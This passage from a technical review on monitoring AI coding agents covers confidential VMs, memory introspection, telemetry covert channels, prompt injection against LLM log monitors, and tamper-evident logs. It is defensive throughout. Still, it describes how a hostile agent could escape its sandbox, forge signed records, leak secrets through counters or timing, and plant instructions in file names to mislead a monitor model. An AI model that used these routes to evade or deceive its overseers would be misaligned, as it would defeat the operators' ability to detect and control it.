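Ghosh thinks leaving activity inside the virtual machine unrecorded is the right tradeoff, because an action has to cross an exit to do harm outside. That is true, but the record at the exit may contain too little detail to reveal the harm. Some approved services also fetch things on a caller's behalf, so an agent could use the public package index for the Go programming language to pass data to a server the operator never approved.

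Security also depends on the host, where the tested setup is weaker than the design. Tracekit Box does not yet use the extra layer of confinement that comes with Firecracker, so an agent that broke out of its virtual machine would have the same user account as the host program. The signer also used that account in every run Ghosh reports, so an escaped agent could have signed false records. Ghosh plans to support a signer on a separate machine. Until then, operators should at least give the signer its own account.

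## What if the environment is encrypted against its own host?

Tracekit Box suits only an operator who trusts the host. A bank that runs its coding agent on a cloud company's server can hide the agent's memory in a confidential virtual machine, but then a monitor in the hypervisor can't read it either, even if the bank asked for the monitor.

### What the host can no longer read

Nono and Kourai (2025), in *Secure Monitoring of Confidential VMs with Isolated Agents*, describe how AMD's version of this protection, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), hides memory:

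1. A security processor on the chip manages a different encryption key for each virtual machine and keeps the keys from the host.
2. When the guest writes to memory, an engine in the memory controller encrypts the data with that guest's key.
3. When the guest reads the data back, the engine decrypts it.
4. When the hypervisor reads the same memory, it gets only encrypted bytes.

*00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) explains that a later version, SEV-SNP, also tracks which pages of memory belong to each guest, so the hardware can refuse the host's attempts to change them. SEV-SNP saves the guest's processor registers in private memory whenever the guest stops running. Arm's design tags each page of physical memory, and the processor checks the tag at every access to keep the hypervisor out.

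Introspection from the hypervisor no longer works because it needs both the registers and the memory. The hardware can't exempt a legitimate monitor because, as Nono and Kourai point out, the processor cannot distinguish it from a dishonest administrator. The protection also applies to peripherals, according to Schwarz and Rossow, so a DPU that reads the server's memory, as NVIDIA's Argus does, should fail too.

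Introspection of ordinary virtual machines is still improving. *Inside Out* presents GOODKIT, which runs observers as small virtual machines beside the hypervisor's management software and lets them read a guest's memory at full speed. But confidential virtual machines are designed to prevent this kind of access.

The host still schedules the guest and normally carries its network and disk traffic, so it could record that the agent contacted an outside server. But the bank would then depend on a record that the cloud company could alter.

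Encryption also does nothing to restrain the agent. The hardware decrypts memory for any program running in the guest, including a malicious package. The bank therefore needs a monitor as much as before, and it has three main options:

- A *small collector inside the guest* copies memory for a monitor elsewhere.
- A *more privileged layer* inside the confidential machine reads the memory from beneath the guest's kernel.
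- A *second confidential virtual machine* handles all of the guest's input and output.

The collector and the privileged layer restore a view of the guest's memory. The second machine does not need that view because it records and controls what enters and leaves the guest.

### SEVmonitor's collector

SEVmonitor, the system that Nono and Kourai built, splits the work between two confidential virtual machines. The machine under observation, the target, contains only a small collector. The monitor that interprets the memory runs in the other machine, so the cloud company cannot read what the monitor has collected. To read part of the target's memory, the two machines go through these steps:

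1. The monitor needs the data at some address, such as the next process record. A library in its machine encrypts the address and sends it to the collector.
2. The collector decrypts the address and copies the 4-kilobyte page that contains it.
3. The collector encrypts the page and sends it back.
4. The library decrypts the page, gives the monitor the data, and keeps the rest of the page in case the monitor needs it next.

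The messages travel over a virtual network or through memory that both machines can access. The host manages both channels, so SEVmonitor encrypts the messages itself. The processor's encryption can't protect the shared memory because each machine has a different key, so neither could read what the other wrote. Instead, the collector creates a new key for the messages and sends it to the monitor, encrypted with the monitor's public key.

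The collector needs a privileged position in the target, where any bug could let an attacker take over the whole machine. Keeping it small is safer because a full monitor has far more code that could contain such bugs.

The collector must also survive an agent that turns hostile. SEVmonitor offers two ways to confine the agent's whole working environment while keeping the collector outside that confinement but still inside the target.

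The lighter way to separate the agent from the collector is to put the agent in a container and the collector in the guest's kernel. An agent that escapes the container still has to compromise the kernel to stop the collector. The stronger way is to put the agent in an *inner virtual machine*, with its own kernel, and the collector in the small hypervisor that runs it. The agent can then have administrator rights over its own kernel without being able to reach the collector. This is already a form of privileged layer, but one created by software in the target.

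Running one virtual machine inside another is slow. To reduce the slowdown, Nono and Kourai used BitVisor and Xen, two hypervisors that leave most devices under the inner machine's direct control. They compared these with KVM, Linux's general-purpose hypervisor, and measured performance loss relative to an unconfined system.

| How SEVmonitor confines the agent | What the agent must compromise to stop the collector | Loss of network throughput | Loss of web-server throughput |
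|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The guest's kernel | 3.8% | None measured |
| Inner virtual machine on BitVisor | BitVisor | 8.9% | 15% |
| Inner virtual machine on Xen | Xen | 11% | 19% |
| Inner virtual machine on KVM, for comparison | KVM | 24% | 32% |

The figures for the inner machines leave out an important source of overhead, SEV itself. Nono and Kourai turned on SEV for the target only in tests with the collector in the guest's kernel. They had built an encrypted inner machine in earlier work but had not yet combined it with SEVmonitor. The stronger version therefore still needs to be tested on an encrypted target, which is what it is meant to monitor.

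Reading memory in this way is also slow. In one test, the monitor needed 119 requests to list 119 processes, because each record contained the address of the next and so they had to be fetched one at a time. Reproducing nine kinds of Linux status file took 717 requests and 2.8 megabytes of data.

*Secure and Efficient Monitoring of Confidential VMs Using Programmable Read-ahead with eBPF* (Uesugi and Kourai, 2026) found that SEVmonitor took up to 82 times as long as ordinary introspection of an unencrypted machine. The paper's successor system, eBPFmonitor, loads a small program into the target's kernel to follow the pointers there and return the results in a batch, which made monitoring three to seven times faster.

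eBPFmonitor confines the monitored system only with a container, and its threat model assumes the guest's kernel is trustworthy, so it is a poor choice for monitoring an agent that might attack the kernel.

The inner machine protects the collector against such an agent, but the agent could still alter the records in its own kernel, and SEVmonitor would copy the altered records to the monitor. SEVmonitor restores the memory access that encryption removed, but it doesn't solve the older problem of interpreting a hostile guest's memory.

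### A more privileged layer

SEV-SNP has four privilege levels within one confidential machine, numbered from VMPL0, the most powerful, to VMPL3. These levels are separate from the usual division between a kernel and ordinary programs. Software at VMPL0 can read all of the machine's memory and decide which pages the other levels may use.

Schwarz and Rossow built 00SEVen on this feature. Their collector runs at VMPL0, and the guest's operating system runs at a less privileged level. The machine's owner connects from a trusted computer over an encrypted channel, after checking signed evidence that the expected collector started. The owner can then read memory and registers, pause the guest during an inspection, or set a trap that reports when a program accesses a chosen page of memory. A trap could catch a change to the kernel's system call table as it happens, rather than at the next periodic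 search.

The protection depends on what the operator puts at VMPL0. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that most non-trivial deployments put a small trusted module there to carry out certain privileged operations for the guest. In a simpler arrangement, the guest's own kernel runs at VMPL0. An agent that exploits the kernel then has the highest privilege in the machine, and no protected layer remains for a monitor. A bank that rents a machine with SEV-SNP should check which arrangement it is getting.

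Other security services can use the same layer. *PS-UIE* (2026), a design for checking the integrity of executable programs, relies on a virtual security chip at VMPL0 to help verify its evidence. Each new service adds code that everything else in the machine has to trust.

In 00SEVen, the host decides which privilege level runs next. Nono and Kourai argue that it could therefore stop the collector and leave the rest of the guest running. In SEVmonitor, software inside the target schedules the collector, so to stop the collector the host would probably have to stop the whole machine, which the owner would notice.

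The host also carries the owner's requests to 00SEVen. The host can't read them, but it could notice that an inspection is about to start and warn a malicious program in the guest. The program could then remove its traces and put them back afterwards. Schwarz and Rossow exclude this kind of collusion from their threat model.

Qu and colleagues address it in RealmEye, a monitor for Arm. Arm's confidential machines have no equivalent of AMD's privilege levels, so RealmEye runs in the *Realm Management Monitor*, the trusted firmware that manages those machines. In periodic mode, the firmware schedules inspections itself, without an outside request. It inspects a guest just before letting it run, so the guest can't change anything during the inspection.

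This makes a warning much harder to time, but the intervals between inspections should still be irregular. Qu and colleagues say that every call to run the guest looks the same to the host, but an inspection takes time, so the host could probably tell afterwards that one had happened. If inspections came at regular intervals, it could predict the next one.

Putting the monitor in firmware carries another risk because it adds code that must interpret memory under a hostile guest's control. A bug in that code could endanger every confidential machine the firmware manages, not just the one under inspection. This risk remains even if, as Qu and colleagues argue, the monitor adds no new trust assumption because the owner already has to trust the firmware.

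Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, apply AMD's privilege levels to AI agents. Their system, Omega, uses three levels of one confidential machine:

- At VMPL0, a trusted monitor checks how the system starts and sets up the levels.
- At VMPL1, a platform launches the agents, checks their messages to tools and to one another against a policy, and records what they do.
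- At VMPL2, the agents run in sandboxes alongside the service that runs their model.

Omega also uses a confidential graphics processor, which hides the model's computations from the host. This would suit the bank, because a confidential machine offers much less privacy if the harness sends the source code to an outside company's model.

Omega puts many agents in one confidential machine to save time and memory. Bodea and colleagues report that starting a separate machine took about 18 seconds and that AMD's technology supports only about 500 of them on each server. But the agents in a shared machine all run at the same privilege level, VMPL2. The hardware protects the platform from the agents but doesn't protect them from one another, so Omega has to sandbox them.

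Bodea and colleagues also assume that a component behaves as expected once Omega has verified it, and they don't defend against it being compromised later. That is a strong assumption for an agent, because a web page can change the agent's behaviour without changing any of the software Omega verified. The policy checks at VMPL1 would still apply to a manipulated agent, so the bank should write the policy assuming the agent will be manipulated.

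### Airlock's paired machines

Airlock puts the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential machines. The agent's machine contains the agent, its tools and OpenShell's broker. It has no usable network card or disk of its own. Its input and output go through a socket device and a file-system device, and software in the supervisor's machine operates both.

To keep the agent's data out of memory that the host can read, Abdollahi and colleagues build on earlier research that lets two confidential machines share memory directly on Arm. The connection works as follows:

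1. Each machine gives the trusted firmware a policy that identifies the other machine by a hash of its initial software.
2. The firmware compares those hashes with its own measurements. It also checks that both policies describe the same shared memory and forbid the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host.
3. The firmware makes the shared memory available to those two machines only.
4. The firmware removes any memory that the agent's machine already shared with the host and blocks later attempts to share more.

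Neither machine can change its policy afterwards, and the host can't add a third machine to the pair. An agent that takes over its own kernel therefore can't open a new memory channel to the host.

The two machines also need to notify each other when data is waiting. A virtual machine usually receives these notifications as *interrupts*, signals that make a processor stop and run a particular piece of code. The host normally delivers them, which gives it a way to attack. Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues showed in *Heckler* (2024) that a malicious hypervisor can break a confidential machine's protection by sending it interrupts at harmful moments. In demonstrations on AMD and Intel processors, the attack bypassed authentication in OpenSSH and in sudo, a program that grants administrator rights.

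In Airlock, the firmware delivers the pair's notifications itself. The processor has a small set of slots for pending interrupts. The firmware reserves one slot on each virtual processor and reports one fewer to the host. When the agent's machine sends a notification, the firmware looks up that machine's partner, checks that both policies allow the notification, and puts it in the reserved slot. If the host tries to send an interrupt with one of the pair's reserved numbers, the firmware blocks it.

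This matters because some notifications are commands. One of the reserved numbers stops the software behind a device, so a host that could forge it might cut the agent off from its files. The protection covers only the pair's own notifications, and the host still manages other interrupts, so Airlock relies on the platform to withstand attacks that use those.

### Policy outside the agent's machine

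The coding agent's network requests work as in standard OpenShell, except that they pass through the socket device and the supervisor opens the connections from its own confidential machine.

Airlock makes a bigger difference to file edits, which bypass the supervisor in standard OpenShell. In Airlock, the agent's entire file system is a directory on the supervisor's machine. A policy engine there must approve each request to open a project file, and the edited text is stored on the same machine. The engine's log would therefore show that the agent had changed the upload script.

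The log would not show everything. The agent's kernel keeps copies of files in memory, so a program can reread one without contacting the supervisor's machine. Programs can also start, stop and exchange data inside the agent's machine without making a file or network request.

The file rules have a weakness if the agent takes over its kernel. The policy engine applies different rules to different user accounts, but it relies on the agent's kernel to identify the account. The bank's restrictions apply to the sandbox's account, so a hostile kernel could report that a request came from the administrator, and the engine would apply whatever rules Airlock sets for that account. The supervisor's machine would still enforce a policy, but perhaps a looser one than the bank intended. It is safest to leave files that the agent must never change out of the shared directory.

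### What Airlock trusts and excludes

Airlock assumes that the agent may control everything in its own machine and may have help from the host. Its trusted computing base consists of the hardware, the firmware and the supervisor's machine, and it also trusts the user to choose a suitable policy.

The supervisor's machine is the largest part of this trusted base that the agent can attack directly, because its software has to process the agent's requests. By default, the prototype handles socket traffic in that machine's kernel, which is faster than using an ordinary process. A bug there could give the agent control of the kernel, the policy and the credentials. A bank more worried about a hostile agent than about speed could use the ordinary process instead. If the supervisor's machine is still compromised, an outside ledger preserves the records made before the attack.

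Abdollahi and colleagues exclude several threats from Airlock's guarantees:

- physical attacks, and flaws in the processor or firmware
- a host that delays or stops either machine
- mistakes in the agent's work, and misuse of services that the policy allows
- tampering with stored files, including replacing them with old versions, unless the operator adds disk protection

Airlock also leaves some covert channels between the agent and a dishonest host. For example, the host still simulates a few device registers, and the agent could encode data in the values or timing of its writes to them. The agent can't use these channels to change the policy, but it could use them to leak the bank's data to the cloud company. On current Arm interrupt hardware, the host can also see that a notification is on its way, although it can't forge one. Abdollahi and colleagues expect the next version of that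 hardware to hide this.

Qu and colleagues did not have a commercial processor with the necessary Arm features, so they checked that the system worked in QEMU, which simulates those features in software. They measured the system's speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+ development board, where a research system called OpenCCA emulates the confidential environment. They note that OpenCCA is for measuring performance and checking functions, and does not provide the security of the real hardware.

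The tests therefore show that the design can run real agent tasks, but not that its isolation would hold against an attack. Abdollahi and colleagues base their security claims on reasoning from the design. Their argument is convincing about which machine controls each exit, but independent attackers should test the firmware and the supervisor's software once suitable processors are available.

Moving the design to other processors would also take work. Intel could add the shared memory and notifications to its own trusted firmware. AMD's design is harder to adapt, and both companies would have to cooperate.

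### What the bank could use

SEVmonitor is probably the easiest of these designs for the bank to try without the cloud company's help. It needs two confidential machines and an addition to the guest's kernel if the agent runs in a container and the channel is a virtual network. 00SEVen protects better against an agent that takes over the kernel, and many clouds already have the SEV-SNP processors it needs. However, the cloud company would also have to install changes to the hypervisor.

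Neither system blocks the agent's connections, so the bank would still need a proxy or supervisor to do that. Airlock can block a connection but doesn't read the agent's memory to identify the process that requested it. A bank with suitable hardware could combine Airlock with a memory monitor such as RealmEye to look for hidden processes behind suspicious connections. The combination would put still more code in the firmware that both systems depend on, so a single flaw there could defeat both.

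## Can exported telemetry leak secrets or mislead the monitor?

Whichever monitor the bank chooses, some telemetry, even if only an alert, has to leave the encrypted machines before anyone can act on it. The agent influences much of that telemetry because it chooses the commands, file names and web addresses. A record can therefore leak information that the bank wanted to keep from the cloud company, or contain text or numbers that mislead whoever reads it.

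### What detailed logs give away

A log that explains an agent's behaviour well usually contains confidential material. At a bank, for example, the prompts may include source code, a command may contain a password, and the sample data may name customers. Whoever runs the monitor can read all of this, and so can any company that stores the logs.

Such leaks can happen without a malicious program. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's service for running AI models on users' personal data, gives examples from ordinary cloud services. A new software version may add routine logging that accidentally records sensitive data. A machine that decrypts users' requests and distributes them among servers may log thousands of those requests while engineers look for a fault.

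A confidential virtual machine doesn't prevent exported telemetry from leaking secrets. Google's *Technology dependencies* explains that the machine's hardware does not control what a workload sends over the network.

### How much a counter can carry

Even if the bank removes every prompt and file name, a *covert channel* may remain, which is a way of passing information through a mechanism not meant to carry it. Suppose the only export is the number of files that programs in the guest have opened. A malicious package can open files in numbers that encode a secret key, and an accomplice at the cloud company can decode them. Counting the files from outside the guest wouldn't prevent this, because the package can still choose how many files it opens, even if the count is correct.

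If a field can take *N* different values and leaves the guest every *T* seconds, it can carry at most

*C* = log₂*N* / *T*

bits per second. A 16-bit counter has 65,536 possible values, so each report carries up to 16 bits. Rounding the count to one of eight levels reduces this to 3 bits.

| What leaves the guest | Bits per second | Bytes per day | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit counter every 10 seconds | 1.6 | 17,280 | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
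| 16-bit counter every minute | 0.27 | 2,880 | 16 minutes |
| Eight levels every 10 seconds | 0.3 | 3,240 | 14 minutes |
| Eight levels every minute | 0.05 | 540 | 85 minutes |

Both reductions make the monitor less useful. Each of the eight levels covers a wide range, so a burst of activity that stays within the usual range doesn't show. With one report a minute, an alert may come almost a minute late, and the monitor can't distinguish 50 files opened in one burst from 50 opened steadily over the minute.

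The reductions protect large secrets much better than small ones. Even at the fastest rate in the table, sending ten megabytes of source code would take about 19 months, but even the slowest channel can send a key within a few hours. Replacing the bank's access keys every hour would make a stolen one expire before the slowest channel could finish sending it, but this doesn't help with a key that decrypts stored data.

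These figures are for one field, and the capacities of separate fields add up. Twenty fields with eight levels each, exported once a minute, carry up to 1 bit per second, enough to send the key in just over four minutes.

An operator should plan as if exported telemetry could leak as many bits as the formula gives, because a telemetry system is designed to deliver each number exactly. Other real channels often carry less. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) measured a channel between programs that share a processor. The sender could choose among 257 values, or about 8 bits, but the measured capacity was 4.0 bits.

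The formula also leaves out signals to an accomplice that don't depend on a field's value, such as the timing, order or absence of a record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a device to check the traffic in and out of an isolated AI cluster, concludes that trying to stop every bit from leaking is probably futile. Some channels would likely survive its defences, including small changes in timing and faked failures. An operator can remove much of the timing signal by having a component outside the guest export records on a fixed schedule, but then urgent records have to wait for the next slot.

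*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes another approach, a program that gives each destination an allowance of hidden bits that refills at a set rate. A scanner estimates how much hidden information each outgoing message could hold. It counts up to 6 bits for every character of base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, so 43 characters would be enough for the key. When the allowance runs out, the program delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

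A budget like this suits an agent's ordinary messages better than its telemetry. An agent could use up a telemetry budget on purpose, so that the monitor stops receiving records just before the agent does something harmful. An operator who sets a telemetry budget should pause the agent when the budget runs out, as well as holding back the records.

### Google's metrics policy

Google's encrypted zone is software that limits what a program inside a confidential virtual machine can send out. Google's *System overview* describes a design in which the untrusted program runs in a sandbox called an *opaque isolate*, which has no network access of its own. An open-source program called the *enforcer* runs in the same machine and controls everything that enters or leaves the isolate. A configuration file called the *manifest* lists the data flows that the enforcer should allow. Outsiders can check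 the privacy rules by reading the enforcer's code and the manifest, even if the program in the isolate is secret.

Google's *Observability* explains how metrics, which are regular measurements such as the number of requests, leave the machine:

1. The isolate produces metrics in a standard format as it handles requests.
2. The enforcer intercepts them before they leave the confidential machine.
3. The enforcer checks them against a metrics policy in the manifest. It removes any metric whose name is not on the list, and any attribute that is not on the list or could take too many values. The isolate can't invent new metrics while it runs.
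4. The enforcer passes the remaining metrics to a logging connection on the host.

Suppose the bank's policy allows a metric for the number of connections, with an attribute that says whether each one succeeded or failed. A malicious package couldn't name a metric after a password or put source code in the attribute, but it could encode a secret in the number of connections it makes. Google describes limits on names and attributes, but not on the numbers or how often they are sent. Its claim that the policy is "defeating covert exfiltration channels" is therefore too strong. The policy blocks the channels that could carry the most data, but the bank would still need to round the numbers and send reports less often.

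The enforcer also restricts debugging. Operators can measure the enforcer's own performance, but they can't take memory dumps or diagnostic traces of an isolate.

The current developer preview has a much larger gap because it doesn't filter *standard output* and *standard error*, the two streams to which programs normally print text. A malicious package could leak the source code by printing it. Google describes this as temporary and plans, in the production version, either to disable these streams or to require a visible emergency-access event before anyone can read them. Until then, the bank shouldn't use the encrypted zone to contain code it distrusts.

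Google's *Future directions* acknowledges that the list of approved metrics limits how much developers can learn about their programs. Google plans to add *differential privacy*, which adds a measured amount of random noise to totals so that nobody can infer whether they include a particular person's data. Google expects this to allow more varied metrics while fully mitigating the risk of covert leaks.

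That expectation seems optimistic. If a package sends the same value in *n* reports, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ, an accomplice can average the reports and reduce the noise to σ/√*n*. Preventing this requires a limit on the total information released over time. Noise is also a poor fit for security monitoring because it is meant to hide small differences in totals. One connection to an unfamiliar server may be the most important event of the day, but it changes a total by only one.

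### Apple's restricted logs

Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers have no general-purpose logging system. Logs and metrics can leave a server only if they are structured, audited and specified in advance. Apple also left out remote login and interactive debugging, so its own engineers can't get around this rule during an outage.

Outside researchers can check part of this arrangement. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, the company has published the source code of the program that filters outgoing logs. It offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a configuration fault that accidentally discloses data. In 2026, Apple began extending the service to Google's data centres, and Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the core privacy requirements remain the same.

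Google and Apple designed their restrictions for different threats. Google assumes the program in the isolate may be malicious. Apple's servers run only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add more while a server is running, so Apple's log rules mainly guard against mistakes and misuse of staff access. A coding agent is closer to Google's case because it has to run new programs, which Apple's rule on signed code would prevent.

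The bank could still adopt Apple's rule for logs, but it would have to decide in advance what information its monitor needs. That is hard when the monitored system is an agent, because the operator is partly looking for behaviour that nobody predicted.

### Hiding content from the wrong reader

The bank could encrypt the full log for its own monitor with a key that only the bank holds, and give the cloud company only a few approved metrics for running the servers. The cloud company would still see the size and timing of the encrypted log, but not its contents. Alternatively, the bank could run the monitor in a second confidential virtual machine, as in SEVmonitor, and export only its verdicts. A yes-or-no verdict every minute could still leak up to 180 bytes a day if the agent learned how to trigger alerts.

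Within the bank, not everyone who reads the log needs to see its full contents. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, suggest replacing fixed identifiers with keyed hashes and keeping the full text in an encrypted or restricted store. A *keyed hash* turns an identifier *x* and a secret key *k* into a code,

*h* = HMAC(*k*, *x*).

A keyed hash always gives the same code for the same identifier, so a monitor can link two events to the same account without revealing whose it was. The hash needs a secret key because account names are easy to guess. With an ordinary hash, anyone could hash a list of likely names and look for matches.

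Keyed hashes don't close the covert channel. If the agent has already opened 1,024 files and the log identifies each by its hash, the agent can signal 10 bits by choosing which one to open next. Hashing also hides file names from the monitor. For example, the monitor couldn't tell that the agent had edited the upload script unless someone had given it that file's hash beforehand.

*Redaction* removes or masks sensitive text instead. Google's *Developer experience* gives the example of an audited component that strips personal details from requests before they reach a proprietary model. The bank could put a similar component between the agent and its log. However, redaction software can only remove secrets it recognises, and an agent can write a password in a form the software doesn't expect. Where possible, it is better to keep the password out of the guest, as Tracekit Box does with its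 placeholders.

Engineers may also turn redaction off to find a fault. Apple's *Recording Private Data in the System Log* (2022), a guide for developers on its ordinary operating systems, shows how to make private values appear in the log. Apple says the setting can apply to software beyond the developer's own app, and it later added a warning about the risks. An operator should make such a setting expire automatically.

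### Telemetry as untrusted input

Besides leaking secrets, telemetry can mislead the monitor, even when every record is accurate. For example, an agent could create a file whose name contains a message to the monitor. A kernel sensor would record the name correctly, but a language model monitoring the log might treat the message as an instruction.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system that uses language models to investigate intrusions, assumes that attackers can write text that appears word for word in the logs. Cloud services record the names of stored objects and many details of each request, and the attacker chooses both. The paper therefore treats logs as untrusted input. It calls this assumption unusual among such systems and recommends making it standard.

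Language models are vulnerable because they do not firmly separate instructions from data. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts them with conventional computers, which can prevent the processor from running anything in memory marked as data. A language model's next step depends on everything in its input, including any text from an attacker.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) measured how often hostile text in logs misled language models doing security work. The averages cover several tasks and kinds of attack:

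| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.6% |
| Structured prompt | 17.3% |
| Sanitised log text | 13.2% |
| Constrained output | 11.8% |

The defences cut the average success rate by more than half, but more than one attack in nine still succeeded against the best of them. Success also varied widely by kind of attack. When gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, summarised logs with a plain prompt, one kind succeeded 96% of the time and another never did. Successful attacks sometimes made the model call the activity harmless, and sometimes made it leave the intrusion out of the summary or describe it mildly, which a reviewer might not notice.

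Attacks succeeded less often when the model had to recommend a response, but those successes were more serious because the model advised doing nothing about a confirmed attack. Even with the strongest defence, one kind of attack succeeded 20% of the time. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but an operator should test the model it uses with hostile text in the logs before relying on it.

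False reports can mislead a system even when they contain no hidden instructions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often each has worked before. An attacker sends false reports that the secure libraries failed and a malicious one succeeded, so the agent starts recommending the malicious one. The paper suggests checking whether one source supplies an unusually large share of the reports, and comparing the events sent with those received. The comparison can reveal tampering in transit but, like sequence numbers, cannot expose a hostile guest that sends false reports from the start.

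### Limiting what hostile telemetry can do

The most restrictive defence replaces free text with *typed fields*, each of which can hold only one kind of value. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) divides an AI agent into two parts. One part reads untrusted text and can pass only simple values, such as whole numbers and true-or-false answers, to the other part, which chooses what to do.

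The developer's monitor could work the same way. One model would read each command and its output, then answer fixed questions, such as whether the command changed a test. A second model would judge the agent from those answers. An injected instruction doesn't fit in a true-or-false field, so it can't reach the second model. The instruction can still cause the first model to give a wrong answer, so ordinary software should fill in a field whenever it can. For example, a program can check whether a test file changed without reading the agent's explanation.

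Typed fields also reduce the capacity of the covert channel, since a true-or-false value carries at most one bit. But they widen the semantic gap, because the second model no longer receives the wording that might reveal the agent's purpose. The bank could keep the full text in a restricted store for a person to read when the typed fields look suspicious.

Some telemetry has to remain as text. Size limits keep a single record from overwhelming the parser or filling the monitor's prompt with irrelevant material. But truncating a long command might remove the harmful part, so the record should note the truncation and give the original length. The operator can also treat unusually long commands as suspicious.

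With strict parsing, the monitor rejects any message that doesn't match the expected format exactly, rather than trying to repair it. The parser also has to encode characters such as line breaks, because otherwise the text after a line break in a file name could look like a new record. The parser can still contain bugs, so it should run in a process with few permissions. On Google's servers, Apple runs the first stage of parsing each request in a separate, isolated process.

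When the monitor is a language model, the log text also needs to be kept separate from its instructions. Marking the log clearly in the prompt helps, but the model can still ignore the marks. Shah and Kathrotia recommend using checks that don't involve a model wherever possible. Where only a model can interpret the text, the model can extract the relevant facts and a fixed rule can make the decision. They also recommend saving the model's prompt and answer so that an auditor can later look for signs of manipulation.

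The monitor must also track where each piece of text came from. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which a simple origin check relied on a label inside the text, and one planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each tool's result to the call that produced it removed the weakness, because the agent's text could no longer supply its own label.

An operator can also limit the harm by giving the monitor few powers. If a monitor can run commands or read other customers' logs, an attacker who misleads it may be able to use those powers. A monitor that can pause the agent but can't approve its requests is safer. An attacker might still persuade it to overlook an action or pause the agent needlessly, but couldn't use it to open a connection that the fixed rules forbid.

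## How can anyone check that the record is genuine and complete?

Suppose the coding agent sends the bank's source code to an outside server on Tuesday, and the bank starts investigating on Friday. By then the investigators have only the monitor's log, and anyone who controlled its storage in the meantime could have changed it. Before relying on the log, they need to check three separate claims:

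- *Integrity*: nobody has altered the records since the monitor wrote them.
- *Completeness*: no record is missing.
- *Origin*: the intended monitor wrote the records, rather than an impostor or a modified version.

Hash chains and Merkle trees provide evidence of integrity, and remote attestation provides evidence of origin. Completeness depends mostly on where the monitor is placed. Similarly, an international standard for financial auditing, cited in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), separates *occurrence*, meaning that the recorded events happened, from completeness.

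### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function, H, turns data of any length into a short code, usually 256 bits long. Any change to the data changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code. A *hash chain* uses these codes to tie each record to all the earlier ones. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed limits on agents' actions, uses the standard formula

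*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is the *i*th record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous code, and ‖ means joining the two. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h*₀.

Suppose the bank's log has four records:

- *r*₁: the agent started installing a package.
- *r*₂: the installer connected to the package index.
- *r*₃: the agent changed the upload script.
- *r*₄: a program connected to the outside server.

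The monitor computes *h*₁ from *h*₀ and *r*₁, then *h*₂ from *h*₁ and *r*₂, and so on, so *h*₄ depends on all four records. An investigator checks the log by repeating the calculation. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' requests from a separate machine, the checking program reports where the chain first breaks and whether the cause is a gap in the numbering, a wrong link to the previous record or a changed record.

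If an attacker edits *r*₃ and leaves the codes alone, the recomputed *h*₃ won't match the stored one. But the formula is public, so an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute *h*₃ and *h*₄. Removing *r*₄ is even easier, because the first three records already form a valid chain ending in *h*₃, as if the agent had stopped after changing the script.

The remedy is an *anchor*, a copy of the latest code that someone keeps where the attacker can't change it. An anchor protects only the records made before it:

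| What the attacker does | Chain alone | With an outside copy of *h*₂ | With an outside copy of *h*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits *r*₃ and leaves the codes alone | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Edits *r*₁ and recomputes every code | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Edits *r*₃ and recomputes *h*₃ and *h*₄ | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Removes *r*₄ | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Prevents the monitor from recording a fifth action | Missed | Missed | Missed |

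Signing each record stops an attacker without the key from editing *r*₃ and recomputing the codes, but not from removing *r*₄, because the three remaining signatures are still valid. An attacker with the key can rewrite everything since the last anchor, so Tracekit Box's signer needs a witness on another machine.

Where to anchor the record depends on who might dispute it. According to *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit. Two organisations that have agreed on an auditor can use a public log or a timestamping service. A public blockchain is worth using when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust. The bank and its cloud company already have a contract, so they could name a timestamping service in it and avoid the blockchain.

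Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder against edits, deletions, reordering and *forks*, in which someone shows different versions of the log to different people. It detected every attack in their simulated workloads, without false alarms. Hashing should make such changes detectable whenever the checker has a genuine anchor, so the tests mainly show that the software works as designed. The results don't apply to records written after an attacker takes over the machine, which may be false from the start.

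In *aiAuthZ*, each code in the hash chain covers a fingerprint of the sensitive contents instead of the contents themselves, so an auditor can still check the chain after the operator erases old prompts and commands. The bank could use this method to limit how long its logs contain customers' names.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inconvenient when an investigator needs to check only one record. In a chain of a million records, the investigator would have to recompute every code between that record and the anchor. A *Merkle tree* makes this much quicker:

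1. The monitor hashes each record.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair.
3. It repeats this until one hash, called the *root*, remains. The root then serves as the anchor.

For the bank's four records, let *a*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ). The root is

*M* = H(H(*a*₁ ‖ *a*₂) ‖ H(*a*₃ ‖ *a*₄)).

To prove that *r*₃ is in the tree, the bank supplies *r*₃ and two hashes, *a*₄ and H(*a*₁ ‖ *a*₂). The investigator hashes *r*₃, combines the result with *a*₄, combines that with the other hash, and checks that the final hash matches the anchored root.

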